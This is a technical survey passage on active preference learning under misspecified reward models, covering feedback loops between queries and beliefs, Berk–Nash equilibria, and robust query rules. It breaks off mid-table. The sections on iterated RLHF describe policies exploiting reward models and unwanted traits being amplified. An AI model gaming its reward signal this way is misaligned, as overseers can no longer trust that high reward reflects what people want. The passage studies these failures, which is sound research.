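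In a Gaussian model with assumed noise level σ, a prediction that is off by e adds e²/(2σ²) to the log loss, so assuming ten times the noise divides the penalty for that error by 100. Log loss can therefore fall even if the fitted curve doesn't improve. In the straight-line example with a flat prior, the slope learned at x = 1 is 1 for any assumed noise level, and the mean squared error stays at 0.033. Assuming more noise only makes the system less confident in the wrong line.

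Raising the assumed noise can also make the model less accurate, and it slows learning. A model with exactly the right curve but ten times the true noise standard deviation diverges from the truth by ln 10 + 1/200 − 1/2, or 1.81 nats. Sloman and colleagues report that the highest misspecification in their simulations fell from 4.44 to 1.85 when they raised the assumed noise, and nearly all of the remaining 1.85 comes from the wrong noise level. In any simulation that started below about 1.8, the change would have made the model worse by this measure. Each answer also counts for a hundredth as much, so the learner needs about 100 times as many answers to become equally certain. Sloman and colleagues acknowledge that the robustness weakens inferences from limited data.

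A smaller increase in the assumed variance would have been a better compromise. The best assumed variance is the true noise variance plus the model's mean squared error. In the most misspecified simulation, this gives a standard deviation of about 314 and a divergence of 1.15. A learner could try to estimate this variance from the size of its prediction errors, but only if it queries points where those errors occur.

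### Two hundred gambles

Sloman and colleagues also simulated a preference experiment. They generated 200 gambles at random, each offering a gain G with probability p and a loss L otherwise. The simulated person either accepts the gamble or takes nothing. The learner assumes expected utility theory, the classical account of rational choice under risk, in a version with one unknown parameter α:

V = p G^α − (1 − p) |L|^α

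The chance of accepting is 1 / (1 + exp(−εV)), where ε corresponds to the noise parameter β. The learner kept its posterior on a grid of 1,001 values of α, so the posterior was practically exact.

In one set of simulations, the person also followed expected utility theory, and in another they followed cumulative prospect theory, which describes real choices better. Cumulative prospect theory replaces p and 1 − p with distorted weights. It also multiplies losses by a factor, between 1 and 2 in these simulations, because people tend to mind losses more than they enjoy equal gains.

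An even bet to win or lose $10 shows why the learner can't adapt. Its model gives this bet a value of zero for every α, so the predicted chance of accepting is always 50%. But with a loss factor of 1.5 and moderate values of 0.5 for both α and the curvature of the weights, a person who follows prospect theory accepts about a third of the time.

When the learner's model was right, loss over the 200 gambles approached its lowest possible value with both random and EIG-chosen questions, and did so faster with the EIG-chosen ones. When the person followed prospect theory, the EIG-chosen questions led to systematically higher loss than random ones over the 100 rounds. Greater misspecification generally meant more bias, though the relationship was weaker than in the linear simulations. Since the posterior was practically exact in both cases, a better approximation would not have removed the EIG-chosen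 questions' disadvantage.

Assuming noisier choices, with ε at 0.1 instead of 1, reduced the bias here as well. In another simulation, the learner fitted a line to a quadratic using yes-or-no answers, and assuming more noise reduced the bias but never eliminated it. The experiments used only simulated people, so they don't measure how badly expected utility theory would do with real users of a preference system.

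### Splitting the error into three parts

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, give a more detailed account of where the error comes from. Let f* be the true function, f̄ the best available model for the questions that will matter later, and f̂ the model the system learned. Averaging over those later questions, called the test distribution, the mean squared error is

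E[(f̄ − f*)²] + E[(f̂ − f̄)²] + 2 E[(f̄ − f*)(f̂ − f̄)]

The first term is the misspecification bias, which no amount of data can reduce. The second is the estimation bias, which measures how far the learned model is from the best available one. The third is a cross term, which is positive if the learned model differs from the best one in the same direction as the best one's errors, and negative if it differs in the opposite direction.

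In the straight-line example with all questions at x = 1, the misspecification bias is 0.0125 and the estimation bias is 0.0208. The cross term is zero because the best least-squares line's error multiplied by x averages to zero over the range, and changing the slope only adds a multiple of x to the line's predictions. The cross term is also zero in linear regression generally, but it can matter with nonlinear models.

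For example, suppose two questions are equally common and the true score on each is 5. The system has three reward models to choose from.

| Model | Prediction on question 1 | Prediction on question 2 | Misspecification bias | Estimation bias | Cross term | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best available | 6 | 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Alternative A | 5 | 6.5 | 0.5 | 1.625 | −1 | 1.125 |
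| Alternative B | 7 | 6.5 | 0.5 | 1.625 | +1 | 3.125 |

A and B are equally far from the best model, but B has nearly three times the error of A. The best model is too high on question 1, and A corrects that mistake while B makes it worse. A system that asked only question 1 would learn A, so its skewed data would do less harm than the estimation bias alone suggests.

Skewed data help, then, if they pull the learned model away from the best one in a direction that offsets the best one's errors, particularly where those errors are large. If the system ends up with a single model from the set, that model can't have a lower error than the best one, so the cross term can at most cancel the estimation bias. A large representative sample would lead the system to the best model anyway, so a skewed dataset can beat a representative one only when the representative one is too small or too noisy to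 identify the best model. This limit doesn't apply to an average over several models, because the average can fall outside the set.

Tang and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the error, building on earlier work by Amortila and colleagues. Leaving out the cross term, it has the form

error ≤ C × (B² + K/n)

B is the best available model's largest error on any question, n is the number of answers, and K depends on the range of the scores and the number of models. C is the largest ratio of any question's density in the test distribution to its density in the training data. If one kind of comparison makes up 10% of later use but only 1% of the queries, C is at least 10.

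This explains why a skewed dataset does lasting harm only under misspecification. More answers shrink the C × K/n term but not the C × B² term, which is zero only when the model is right. If the query rule never selects some question that will matter later, C is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. Drawing a share ε of the queries from the test distribution keeps C at or below 1/ε.

The full bound also contains the cross term, averaged over the training questions instead of the test questions, and a positive average lowers the bound. A model that fits the training questions at least as well as f̄ must have a zero or negative average on them, so a positive average can arise only by chance in a small sample and is rare with plenty of data.

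Tang and colleagues propose a query rule that favors questions that are informative, representative and likely to offset the model's errors. In simulations of locating a signal source and of measuring drug concentrations, this rule had the lowest error and also the most skewed data. They take this as evidence that representativeness isn't all that matters, which seems right. It is weaker evidence for the cross term. The rule also did best when they fitted a line to a quadratic, where the cross term is zero, so something else must have contributed.

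### Overstating how consistent people are

Even if the reward model can represent what the person wants, the system can be wrong about how the person's preferences affect their answers. The most common error is a wrong value for β, which measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Many systems leave it at 1 or set it by a rule of thumb.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that an agent acting on what it had learned lost much more reward when the assumed β was too high than when it was too low. They simulated people guiding an agent across a grid of coloured tiles, and computed the posterior over 1,000 candidate reward functions. Setting β too low hardly reduced performance, although it made the estimated reward values less accurate.

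Their proofs help explain the difference. If the person never makes a mistake, the true reward function fits the answers at least as well as any other, whatever β the system assumes. But the probability of a mistaken answer under the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.

Suppose a system has two hypotheses: A is better than B by one unit of reward, or B is better than A by one unit. It asks a person the same question three times to find out which is true. The person's true β is 1, so each answer is right 73% of the time, and at least two of the three are wrong in 18% of sessions. If the system also assumes β = 1, then after two wrong answers and one right one it assigns 73% probability to the wrong hypothesis and has good reason to keep asking. If it assumes β = 10, it assigns 99.995%. The EIG of another question is then close to zero, so the session may well end.

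In active learning, a wrong β affects both which query the system chooses and how it interprets the answer. Ghosal and colleagues separated these effects by letting a system choose between comparisons, demonstrations and a stop button, and giving it the correct β for one step, both or neither. In one case, the simulated person was very reliable in comparisons (β = 10) and very unreliable in demonstrations (β = 0.1), while the default β was 1 for every kind of feedback. The correct β mattered most for choosing queries, because it led the system to ask for comparisons. In another case, the default of 10 was too high for every kind of feedback, and demonstrations were the most reliable. The system mostly asked for demonstrations with either the default or the correct β, and the correct β mattered more for interpreting them.

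They also tested seven people, who gave feedback on known reward functions under a time limit and with slippery controls for the demonstrations. Estimating β from each person's other answers improved learning from demonstrations, and improved learning more when the system chose between demonstrations and comparisons. It made no significant difference for comparisons alone, which the participants answered almost perfectly. The study is small, and its designers made the demonstrations hard on purpose.

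Ghosal and colleagues recommend erring towards a low β when a good estimate isn't available. This is much the same as assuming noisier answers, and it likewise requires extra questions.

### Mistakes that a single noise level can't describe

Estimating β helps less if the person's mistakes follow a pattern. Ghosal and colleagues simulated demonstrators who were short-sighted and also paid too much attention to extreme rewards. The agent lost 37% of the achievable reward with the default β, 11% with a fitted one, and 5% when it was given the actual biases. With demonstrators who were too optimistic about what would happen, fitting β did not help.

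*Human irrationality* (2021) compares the harm that irrational behaviour does to reward inference with the harm done by modelling that behaviour wrongly. In tests on random decision problems and a simulated car, wrongly assuming that the person was noisily rational (with β = 10) hurt inference far more than changing the kind of irrationality did when the system used the correct model. For example, a short-sighted person may walk towards a small nearby reward because they don't plan far enough ahead to consider a larger, more distant one. A system that assumes far-sighted planning infers that the person doesn't value the larger reward much.

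How accurate a model of the person has to be depends on what kinds of error are possible. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that an arbitrarily small error can be enough to ruin the inferred reward, if an adversary places it on exactly the actions in the dataset. They consider this unlikely in practice. They also proved a reassuring result for behaviour whose log-probability is strongly concave in the reward parameters θ:

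average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the real person and the model

where c measures the strength of the concavity. Under this assumption, a better model of the person guarantees a tighter limit on the reward error. The divergence is averaged over the situations in the data. Hong and colleagues studied demonstrations, in which the person's own behaviour determines those situations. If the same reasoning carries over to chosen queries, the limit depends on how accurate the model is for the questions the rule prefers, which may be the ones where it is worst.

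Another problem with comparisons between pieces of text is that people notice some differences more easily than others. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models this by letting β vary from question to question. A person's answers may split 50:50 because two responses are equally good, or because one contains a serious error that is hard to spot. A Bradley–Terry model treats both cases as a small difference in reward. After enough such answers, its posterior concentrates on a small difference, and active selection is unlikely to choose that question again.

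Uneven attention can even reverse a ranking, as Xing shows with three items. Suppose response A is the best, B is second and C is worst, but A's advantages take effort to see, while B is obviously more polished than C. The person picks A over B 55% of the time, A over C 55%, and B over C 80%, so the better response in each pair wins more often than not. But if the system queries all three pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks the responses by their total share of wins, which is 1.10 for A, 1.25 for B and 0.65 for C. The fit therefore puts B first and predicts that B will beat A 55% of the time. If the system instead queries A and B more than 2.5 times as often as each of the other pairs, the fit puts A first, even though the person's preferences haven't changed.

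Data from real people show signs of the same problem. In Chatbot Arena votes comparing language models, Xing found circular patterns that are too large to be sampling noise and that no single score per model can reproduce. In a dataset of perceptual judgements, some people's choices responded about six times as strongly as others' to a difference of the same size.

Xing also proves that choices alone can't distinguish a small difference in reward from a large one that people overlook, so collecting more choices won't help, however well the system selects the pairs. Other measurements might distinguish the two. In the perceptual dataset, response times carried information about the size of the difference that a single choice did not.

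## Feedback loops between the reward model and its queries

When every available reward model is wrong, the questions a system asks determine which one it learns. If the system chooses its own questions, its current reward model also determines what it asks next, so a mistake in the model can influence the data needed to correct it.

### The loop as a map

In each round, beliefs lead to questions, questions lead to answers, and answers lead to new beliefs. Suppose the system's beliefs are centred on a parameter setting θ, and write π_θ(Q) for the share of its questions that are Q while it holds them. If it went on asking in those proportions, Bayes' rule would settle on

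F(θ) = the θ′ that minimises Σ π_θ(Q) × KL( true answer probabilities for Q ‖ model's answer probabilities for Q under θ′ )

This is the rule for a fixed set of questions, except that the shares now depend on θ. A self-confirming state is a θ for which F(θ) = θ, meaning that the system asks the questions that θ leads to and the answers lead it back to θ. If the posterior put all its probability on θ, every question would have an EIG of zero, so π_θ here means the questions the rule prefers as the posterior narrows towards θ.

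An approximate posterior adds a step to the map from old beliefs to new ones, because the new beliefs come from approximating the update on the answers. This step can create self-confirming states that wouldn't exist under exact inference. The delivery robot whose approximation gave quiet a probability of zero is in such a state, because it never asks about the motor and no answer about the table can raise that probability.

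Linear models with numerical answers and constant noise have no loop of this kind, because their expected information gain (EIG) does not depend on the answers. With yes-or-no answers, a wrong belief about the person can change the next question.

The loop can end in four ways.

| Outcome | What the answers do | What a check on the collected data finds |
|---|---|---|
| Self-correction | Favour a better setting than the current one | Bad predictions at first, then better ones |
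| Permanent blind spot | Never bear on the matter the system has wrong | Nothing |
| Self-confirmation of a wrong model | Favour the current setting, although it is wrong elsewhere | Little or nothing |
| Cycling | Favour whichever setting the system doesn't currently hold | Predictions that keep failing |

A blind spot can occur even if the model contains the truth. But if the posterior is also exact and some question in the pool would remove the blind spot, an EIG rule will eventually select that question. As the system learns about everything else, the EIG of the other questions falls towards zero, until the neglected question has the highest score. When an EIG rule uses a model that contains the truth, a permanent blind spot therefore comes from an approximation that has lost a possibility, a session that ends too soon, or a pool that lacks the right question.

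The robot with only a speed model and a furniture model can show self-confirmation or cycling, depending on how it breaks the tie between its two questions. Its user wants quiet, so answers about a tiled fast route favour the furniture model and answers about a carpeted one favour the speed model. If the robot asks about tiled fast routes when it leans towards furniture and carpeted ones when it leans towards speed, whichever model gets ahead tends to stay ahead. After a single answer in favour of furniture, there is a one in nine chance that the speed model ever draws level again. The furniture model also predicts the answers to the tiled question perfectly. If the robot breaks ties the opposite way, it asks the question whose answers favour the model it leans away from, so it keeps switching between the two.

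### Berk–Nash equilibrium

Economists have studied the same loop in people and firms that learn from the results of their own choices. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, gave the general definition of its resting point. A strategy is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if it is optimal under some belief that gives probability only to the parameter settings that minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, weighted by how often each action occurs. The name refers to Robert Berk, who showed in 1966 that a learner with a wrong model settles on the best-fitting settings when the learner's actions don't affect the data.

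If the model contains the truth, a Berk–Nash equilibrium is also a self-confirming equilibrium, an older idea in which each player is right about everything they observe but may be wrong about actions nobody takes. Such errors about untaken actions correspond to a blind spot. If the model does not contain the truth, players can also be wrong about actions they take repeatedly.

Their main theorem covers players who start with a prior that rules out no parameter setting, update by Bayes' rule and maximise only their current payoff. Small random shocks to the payoffs make their choices vary smoothly with their beliefs. If behaviour settles down, it settles on a Berk–Nash equilibrium, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it settles. They also prove a partial converse, in which an equilibrium can be the certain long-run outcome for some priors, provided that all the best-fitting settings predict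 the same outcomes for the actions taken and that players may make mistakes that vanish over time. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021), in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, later proved that only "uniform" equilibria can last, meaning those in which the action stays optimal whichever best-fitting setting the agent believes.

One of Esponda and Pouzo's examples has no equilibrium with a single fixed choice. A seller can charge 2 or 10, and average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one. The seller assumes that average sales equal a − b × price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The true values, a = 42 and b = 4, are outside these ranges. After a long time at the low price, the best fit is a = 40 and b = 3, which matches sales at that price but predicts sales of 10 at the high price. The seller then expects revenue of 100 instead of 68 and raises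 the price. Average sales at the high price are only 2, and every pair of values that fits this predicts revenue above 50 at the low price, against 20 at the high one, so the seller lowers the price again. In the only equilibrium, the seller charges the low price 35 times out of 36 and believes that both prices bring in about 67.

The theorem is about agents who seek reward, but the first of its proof's two steps holds for any rule that picks actions from beliefs, including one that picks questions to gain information. So if a system's mix of questions settles, its exact posterior concentrates on the settings that best fit that mix. The second step requires choices that vary smoothly with beliefs. A rule that always picks the top-scoring question can switch questions after a tiny change in the posterior, so the guarantee doesn't extend to it directly.

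### When a wrong model settles and when it cycles

Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack (2017), in *Active learning with a misspecified prior*, give an exact answer for a simpler case. Their agent considers only two possible payoff functions, 0 and 1, and neither is true. Time is continuous and the noise is Gaussian. While the agent takes action a, the log odds of function 1 over function 0 drift at the rate

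Δ(a) = KL(0, a) − KL(1, a)

where KL(0, a) is the divergence between the true payoffs from a and those that function 0 predicts. Let a₁ be the action that is best if function 1 is right. The agent can become certain of function 1 by taking a₁ only if Δ(a₁) is positive, so that a₁ produces evidence for the belief that led to it. The same test with the sign reversed applies to function 0. If both beliefs fail the test and the agent never takes an action that is uninformative, the beliefs never settle. If one function is closer to the truth for every action, they always do.

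In their version of the pricing problem, a seller chooses between prices of −1, 0 and 1 (rescaled). At price 1, function 1 predicts a profit of 1, function 0 predicts −3, and the true average is −1.3. The true average is closer to function 0's prediction (1.7 away) than to function 1's (2.3 away), so a seller who believes function 1 and therefore charges 1 collects evidence against function 1. At price −1, the functions' roles are reversed. At price 0, both functions predict the same profit, so the seller learns nothing.

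An impatient seller drifts to intermediate beliefs, where price 0 looks best, and stays there permanently. A patient seller considers more information worth its cost, so it never charges price 0 and cycles forever. An EIG rule resembles the patient seller because it never picks a question with zero EIG while the pool has a better one. It avoids getting stuck in this way, but under a wrong model it may cycle forever instead. Fudenberg and colleagues note that the seller may not notice that the model is wrong, since any sequence of profits is possible under either function.

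### When learning makes things worse

Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, show how a loop can enlarge a small fixed error. Their agent is certain of its own ability but overestimates it. Output depends on ability, on an unknown external factor and on how well the agent's action fits that factor:

output = ability + factor − loss from a mismatch between action and factor + noise

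When output is lower than the agent expected, it attributes the shortfall to the external factor and adjusts its action accordingly. The new action is less suited to the factor's true value, so output falls further and the agent becomes more pessimistic.

Suppose true ability and the true factor are both 0, and each unit of mismatch reduces output by about 0.8 units. The table shows the estimate of the factor at which the agent stops being surprised.

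| Agent's error about its ability | Estimate if the action stays at the best value | Estimate if the agent chooses its action | Output lost in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too high by 1 | −0.56 | −5 | 4 |
| Too low by 1 | 5 | 0.56 | 0.44 |

Letting the overconfident agent act on what it learns makes its error nine times as large. With underconfidence, the same feedback shrinks the error, because an agent that changes its action for the wrong reason gets less output and takes this as a sign that the factor is worse than it thought. Heidhues and colleagues proved that the loss from underconfidence can't exceed the original error, while the loss from overconfidence can be any multiple of it.

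They also proved that beliefs converge to such a point with probability one, if there is only one and the output function meets some regularity conditions. The proof also assumes that the agent maximises current output and that the noise has a log-concave distribution, such as a Gaussian. The self-defeating pattern arises only if the best action responds much less to ability than to the factor, or responds to the two in opposite directions. In the long run the agent predicts its average output correctly, so its beliefs pass a test that compares the noise it infers with the true noise distribution. *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* reports the same pattern in people, and finds that letting a biased person experiment was sometimes counterproductive.

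A preference-learning system with a fixed false assumption, such as a noise parameter β that is too high, can also fit unexpected answers only by changing its other estimates. Its later questions may enlarge or shrink the resulting error, depending on details that none of these theorems cover for an EIG rule.

### A person who values accuracy and length

Suppose a person scores written answers as 3 × accuracy + length, where accuracy runs from 0 (wrong) to 1 (right) and length is in hundreds of words. The person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1. The system's reward model can represent only length, as w × length, and the system has to learn w.

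The pool contains two kinds of pairs. A rewrite pair shows two versions of the same answer, one 200 words longer than the other, so both are equally accurate. An ordinary pair shows a right answer and a wrong one whose lengths differ by 50 words. The right answer is shorter in three quarters of ordinary pairs.

On rewrite pairs, the true score gap is 2, so the person picks the longer version 88% of the time. A reward model with w = 1 reproduces this rate exactly.

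| Kind of pair | Predicted chance that the longer answer wins (w = 1) | Actual chance | Pairs the model ranks correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite | 88% | 88% | 100% |
| Ordinary | 62% | 30% | 25% |

An EIG rule keeps the system asking about rewrite pairs. For a narrow posterior around w = 1, a pair's EIG is proportional to the square of its length gap times p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance that the longer answer wins. This product is 0.42 for rewrite pairs and 0.059 for ordinary ones. The system therefore asks only about rewrites and learns w = 1, which leads it to choose rewrites again.

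If a developer then holds back some of the answers and tests the model on them, its probabilities are perfectly calibrated, and no reward model could predict those answers better. Yet the model puts three-quarters of ordinary pairs in the wrong order.

Starting from better data helps only temporarily. A system trained only on ordinary pairs would learn a w of about −1.7, and by favouring shorter answers it would rank 75% of those pairs correctly. But at that value of w, rewrite pairs still have more than twice the expected information gain (EIG) of ordinary pairs, so the system would start asking about them, and with enough labels it would end up at w = 1.

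The model here has only one parameter, so the system can compute its posterior almost exactly, and a better approximation would change nothing. A neural reward model that can represent accuracy could fail in the same way if its approximate posterior left no uncertainty about accuracy. For example, an ensemble whose members all ignore accuracy would give these pairs the same scores. A better approximation could help in that case, because the model can express the missing possibility.

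Testing the model on pairs that the query rule didn't choose would expose the problem quickly. Over 20 random ordinary pairs, the model predicts that the longer answer will win about 12 times, but the person would pick it only about 6 times, roughly three standard deviations below the prediction.

### The second loop, through the policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback adds another loop. A language model, called the policy, writes the responses that people compare. Developers train a reward model on the comparisons, then train the policy to write responses that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for diverging too far from the initial policy. In iterated training, the new policy writes the next set of responses. The query rule can only choose among these responses, so the reward model influences both which comparisons are available and which ones the rule selects.

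In the length example, a policy trained with w = 1 writes longer answers. If it adds words without affecting accuracy, the new comparisons are more rewrite pairs, and they confirm w = 1. If the extra words introduce mistakes, the new comparisons can correct the model. Suppose every 100 added words lower accuracy by 0.5. The answer then loses 1.5 and gains 1, a net change of −0.5 per 100 words, so the person prefers the shorter answer and w = −0.5 fits the new answers best.

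The correction is only partial, because the model still can't represent accuracy. It now rewards brevity, so the policy will shorten its answers. If very short answers leave out things the person needs, the next round of comparisons will raise w again. Keeping the earlier comparisons in the training set would damp these swings in w.

### Experiments that repeat the training

The best evidence for self-correction comes from Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They ran four rounds of training with a policy of 410 million parameters. A fixed "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human annotators, and the reward models trained on its labels had 70 or 160 million parameters. They collected comparisons for 1,000 instructions in each round and repeated most settings with eight random seeds.

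In the first round, policies that moved far from their starting point exploited the reward model. Its scores kept rising while the gold score fell below zero. By the fourth round this collapse no longer happened if each round restarted from the original policy, and the gap between the two scores had narrowed. The new comparisons included responses that the earlier reward model had scored too highly, so the gold model's labels showed that model's errors. Training on the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones. The gains flattened after about three rounds, and some exploitation remained.

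The loop did not recover when each round continued from the previous policy. After so much training, those policies gave less varied responses, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Policies that restarted learned from similar reward models, so the damage persisted mainly in the policy.

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, studied a case closer to the length example. They built a language model whose better responses also tended to have an irrelevant trait, in one version the use of a particular word. A language model judge ranked the responses by quality. In 41.21% of the resulting pairs only the preferred response had the trait, and in 0.12% only the rejected one did. The reward model learned to favour the trait. When two responses were otherwise similar, it scored the one with the trait higher in 76.9% of pairs, although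 the judge preferred the one without it in 79.4%.

The judge's dislike of the trait could have corrected the reward model, but the policy rarely wrote pairs that differed only in the trait. Hahm and colleagues then repeated the training for five rounds, adding new comparisons each time. In the first three rounds the trait spread to almost every response. Its growth slowed in the fourth round and was much weaker in the fifth, but response quality also improved more slowly. By then both responses in most new pairs had the trait, so those pairs provided no information about it and diluted the earlier pairs that had favoured it. This dilution is a weaker correction than learning that the judge dislikes the trait.

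The reward model's error explains only part of the amplification. Four reward models trained on other data also preferred the version without the trait in matched pairs. They still selected responses that had it, because this policy's responses with the trait really were better. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether ordinary language models develop such a link between quality and an unwanted trait.

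Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, isolated the reinforcing half of the loop. They gave language models a trait, such as superstitious optimism, and trained each new version on output from the one before. One set of experiments used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The preferred response came from the latest version and the rejected one from the original model. Traits grew reliably, in some runs to an extreme, when training continued from the latest version, but mostly didn't grow when each cycle restarted from the original model. Ordinary training on the model's own output rarely amplified traits. With generated documents, for example, it did so in 12 of 270 trials.

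Nobody in that design could prefer the response without the trait, so self-correction was impossible. But the design does show that repeated training needn't amplify a trait, even when every comparison favours it. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) suggests one reason why continuing from the latest policy is riskier. Iterative DPO often uses that policy as the reference point for the next round, so a bias in it enters the next training objective.

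Response length has drifted in real training. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes work by Liu and colleagues in which iterative DPO made responses better but also wordier. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025), two common corrections shortened the responses of an iteratively trained model by only about 1% and 6%. These results are consistent with a loop that rewards length, but they don't rule out that longer responses were more useful.

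### What decides between correction and reinforcement

New comparisons correct a reward model's error only if the responses being compared differ in the trait the model misjudges. A policy that exploits the error often makes such comparisons possible, because it tends to produce bad responses that score well. Comparing these with better responses provides strong evidence of the error. The comparisons provide little such evidence if the policy produces only one kind of response, or if the unwanted trait always appears with something people like.

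For a fresh comparison to correct the reward model, the annotator must also notice the fault. If padded answers contain errors that annotators overlook, a fresh comparison reinforces the model's mistake as readily as an old one did. In the simulations by Wolf and colleagues, the gold model's own scores defined what was good, so no errors could be overlooked, which makes their results a favourable case.

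The reward model must then be able to learn from the answers. A model that can't represent accuracy can only move its error elsewhere. An approximate posterior that is too narrow may barely change in response to a surprising answer. Restarting the policy each round helps because the policy would otherwise keep what it learned from the faulty reward model after that model is replaced.

Evidence about real reward models is thin. The theorems describe agents that have a few parameters, perform exact Bayesian updating, and choose actions for the payoff. The training experiments used simulated or artificial judges in every round and drew the comparisons from policies without using an EIG rule. None tracked an approximate posterior over several rounds to see whether its errors made the loop better or worse. The experiments show that both correction and reinforcement can happen in language models,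 but they don't establish how often a preference system that picks its own questions ends up in a self-confirming state.

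## Query rules that allow for a wrong model

Expected information gain (EIG) depends on the model's own predictions of the answers, so a wrong model distorts the choice of queries as well as the conclusions. Some researchers have changed the formula to allow for this. A developer can also keep the formula and add randomly drawn questions. The answers to these questions can go into the training data, or they can form an audit set that the system never uses for learning or choosing queries.

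| Method | What it guards against | What the developer must supply | Cost if the model is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin design | Moderate errors in the assumed distribution of answers | A level of trust in the model | Slower learning, because each answer counts for less |
| Generalised Bayesian design | Outliers and wrong noise assumptions | A loss function and a learning rate | None in some tests, large in others |
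| R-IDeA | A model that can't represent the true function | The distribution of later questions, and tuning settings | None in one test, large in another |
| Discriminatory information | Failures that the developer can describe | A second model that includes the failure | Queries spent on checking the model |
| Random queries in the training data | Neglect of parts of the pool | A pool that resembles later use | Less information from those queries |
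| Random audit set | Failures that nobody notices | A pool that resembles later use | Labels that don't train the model |

### Maximin design

In *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) treat query selection as a game against an imagined opponent called nature. The experimenter chooses a query, or a probability distribution over queries. Nature then replaces p, the assumed joint distribution of parameters and answers, with a distribution q that makes the answers as uninformative as possible. If q were unrestricted, nature would make the answers independent of the parameters, and no query would be informative. The game therefore requires the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p, averaged over the queries, to be at most ρ. The experimenter maximises the information that the answers still provide in the worst case.

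A Lagrange multiplier β turns the budget into a penalty, and nature's problem then has an exact solution. With α = β/(1 + β), which lies between 0 and 1, the score to maximise is

I_α(Q) = [α / (α − 1)] × ln Σ_y [ Σ_θ p(θ) P(y | Q, θ)^α ]^(1/α)

with integrals in place of sums for continuous quantities. This is Sibson's α-mutual information. A small budget puts α close to 1, where the score equals EIG. As α approaches 0, every query's score falls to zero.

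The solution also changes how the experimenter learns. The worst-case posterior is proportional to p(θ) × P(y | Q, θ)^α, so at α = 0.1 it takes ten answers to move beliefs as far as one answer would under Bayes' rule. For α near 1, the score is approximately

I_α(Q) ≈ EIG(Q) − ½ (1 − α) × Var[ ln(posterior / prior) ]

The rule therefore marks down queries whose information gain varies a lot from one outcome to another.

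For a single numerical answer with Gaussian noise, the score is ½ ln(1 + α xᵀΣx / σ²). This is the ordinary EIG with a noise variance of σ²/α, so maximin design is equivalent here to the noise inflation that Sloman and colleagues tried. Given the same posterior, it ranks single queries exactly as EIG does, but it can rank batches differently. Like noise inflation, it wouldn't correct the slope in the example of a line fitted to a curve.

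Abdulsamad and colleagues tested the method on two problems. In one, a linear regression, the experimenter assumes Gaussian noise but the real noise has heavier tails. The root-mean-square error of the estimated parameters was 0.257 at α = 1 and 0.247 at α = 0.056. Choosing good queries mattered far more than robustness, since random queries gave errors of 0.682 and 0.462.

The other problem was an A/B test, which divides 100 people between two versions of a product to estimate each version's success rate. The real counts varied more than the assumed binomial model allows. The error fell by a third, from 0.106 at α = 1 to 0.071 at α = 0.115. Most of the gain seems to come from the cautious updating, since a rival rule at α = 0.147 had an error of 0.076 with nearly the same split as ordinary EIG (39 people in group A, compared with 41). The maximin rule had an error of 0.071, but it put nobody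 in group A, so the test gave no information about that version. A preference system that chose questions in the same way could leave out a whole topic.

Because noisy estimates of the score can rank a query first by chance, the paper also proposes drawing the query at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ × estimated score) if all queries start out equally likely. In a ten-dimensional regression, the queries chosen this way fell short of the best possible score by 0.018 on average, compared with 0.282 for an optimiser that trusted the noisy estimates. The method reduces the numerical error in estimating the score but does not correct errors in the posterior. In principle, the recorded probabilities could also supply LURE weights. But the experiments set λ to one million, which makes a query that scores 0.001 less e^1000 times less likely, so the choice is practically deterministic.

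### Generalised Bayesian design

Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, replace the likelihood with a loss ℓ, which measures how badly a parameter setting fits an answer. Beliefs move from the prior π(θ) to a Gibbs posterior,

π(θ | Q, y) ∝ π(θ) × exp(−ω ℓ(θ; Q, y))

where the learning rate ω sets how much each answer counts. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood and ω is 1, this is Bayes' rule. The same loss with a smaller ω gives the maximin update.

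Another loss, weighted score matching, compares the slope of the model's log-density with that of the true log-density, and gives less weight to answers far from a central value γ. The loss squares this weight, which is proportional to 1/√(1 + (y − γ)²/c²), so an answer 3c from γ counts roughly a tenth as much as one at γ.

To choose a query, the system maximises the Gibbs expected information gain:

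GEIG(Q) = Σ_y w(y | Q) × KL( Gibbs posterior ‖ prior )

w(y | Q) ∝ Σ_θ π(θ) exp(−ω ℓ(θ; Q, y))

Ordinary EIG weights each possible answer by its predicted probability. Here the weights come from the loss, so an answer that looks like an outlier has less influence on the choice of query and on the beliefs that follow. The weights didn't sum to 1 in the original version of November 2025, but an October 2026 revision normalizes them. With a log-likelihood loss, the revised score equals the maximin score for linear regression.

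Barlas and colleagues compared four combinations of query rule and updating method on four simulated problems. The table shows the results when outliers contaminated 30–50% of the answers. The first three rows give the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between the predicted and true distributions of answers that is zero when they match. The last row gives the root-mean-square error. The robust loss was weighted score matching in the first three problems and the log-likelihood with ω = 0.6 in the last.

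| Problem | EIG, Bayes' rule | Random queries, robust loss | EIG, robust loss | Gibbs EIG, robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
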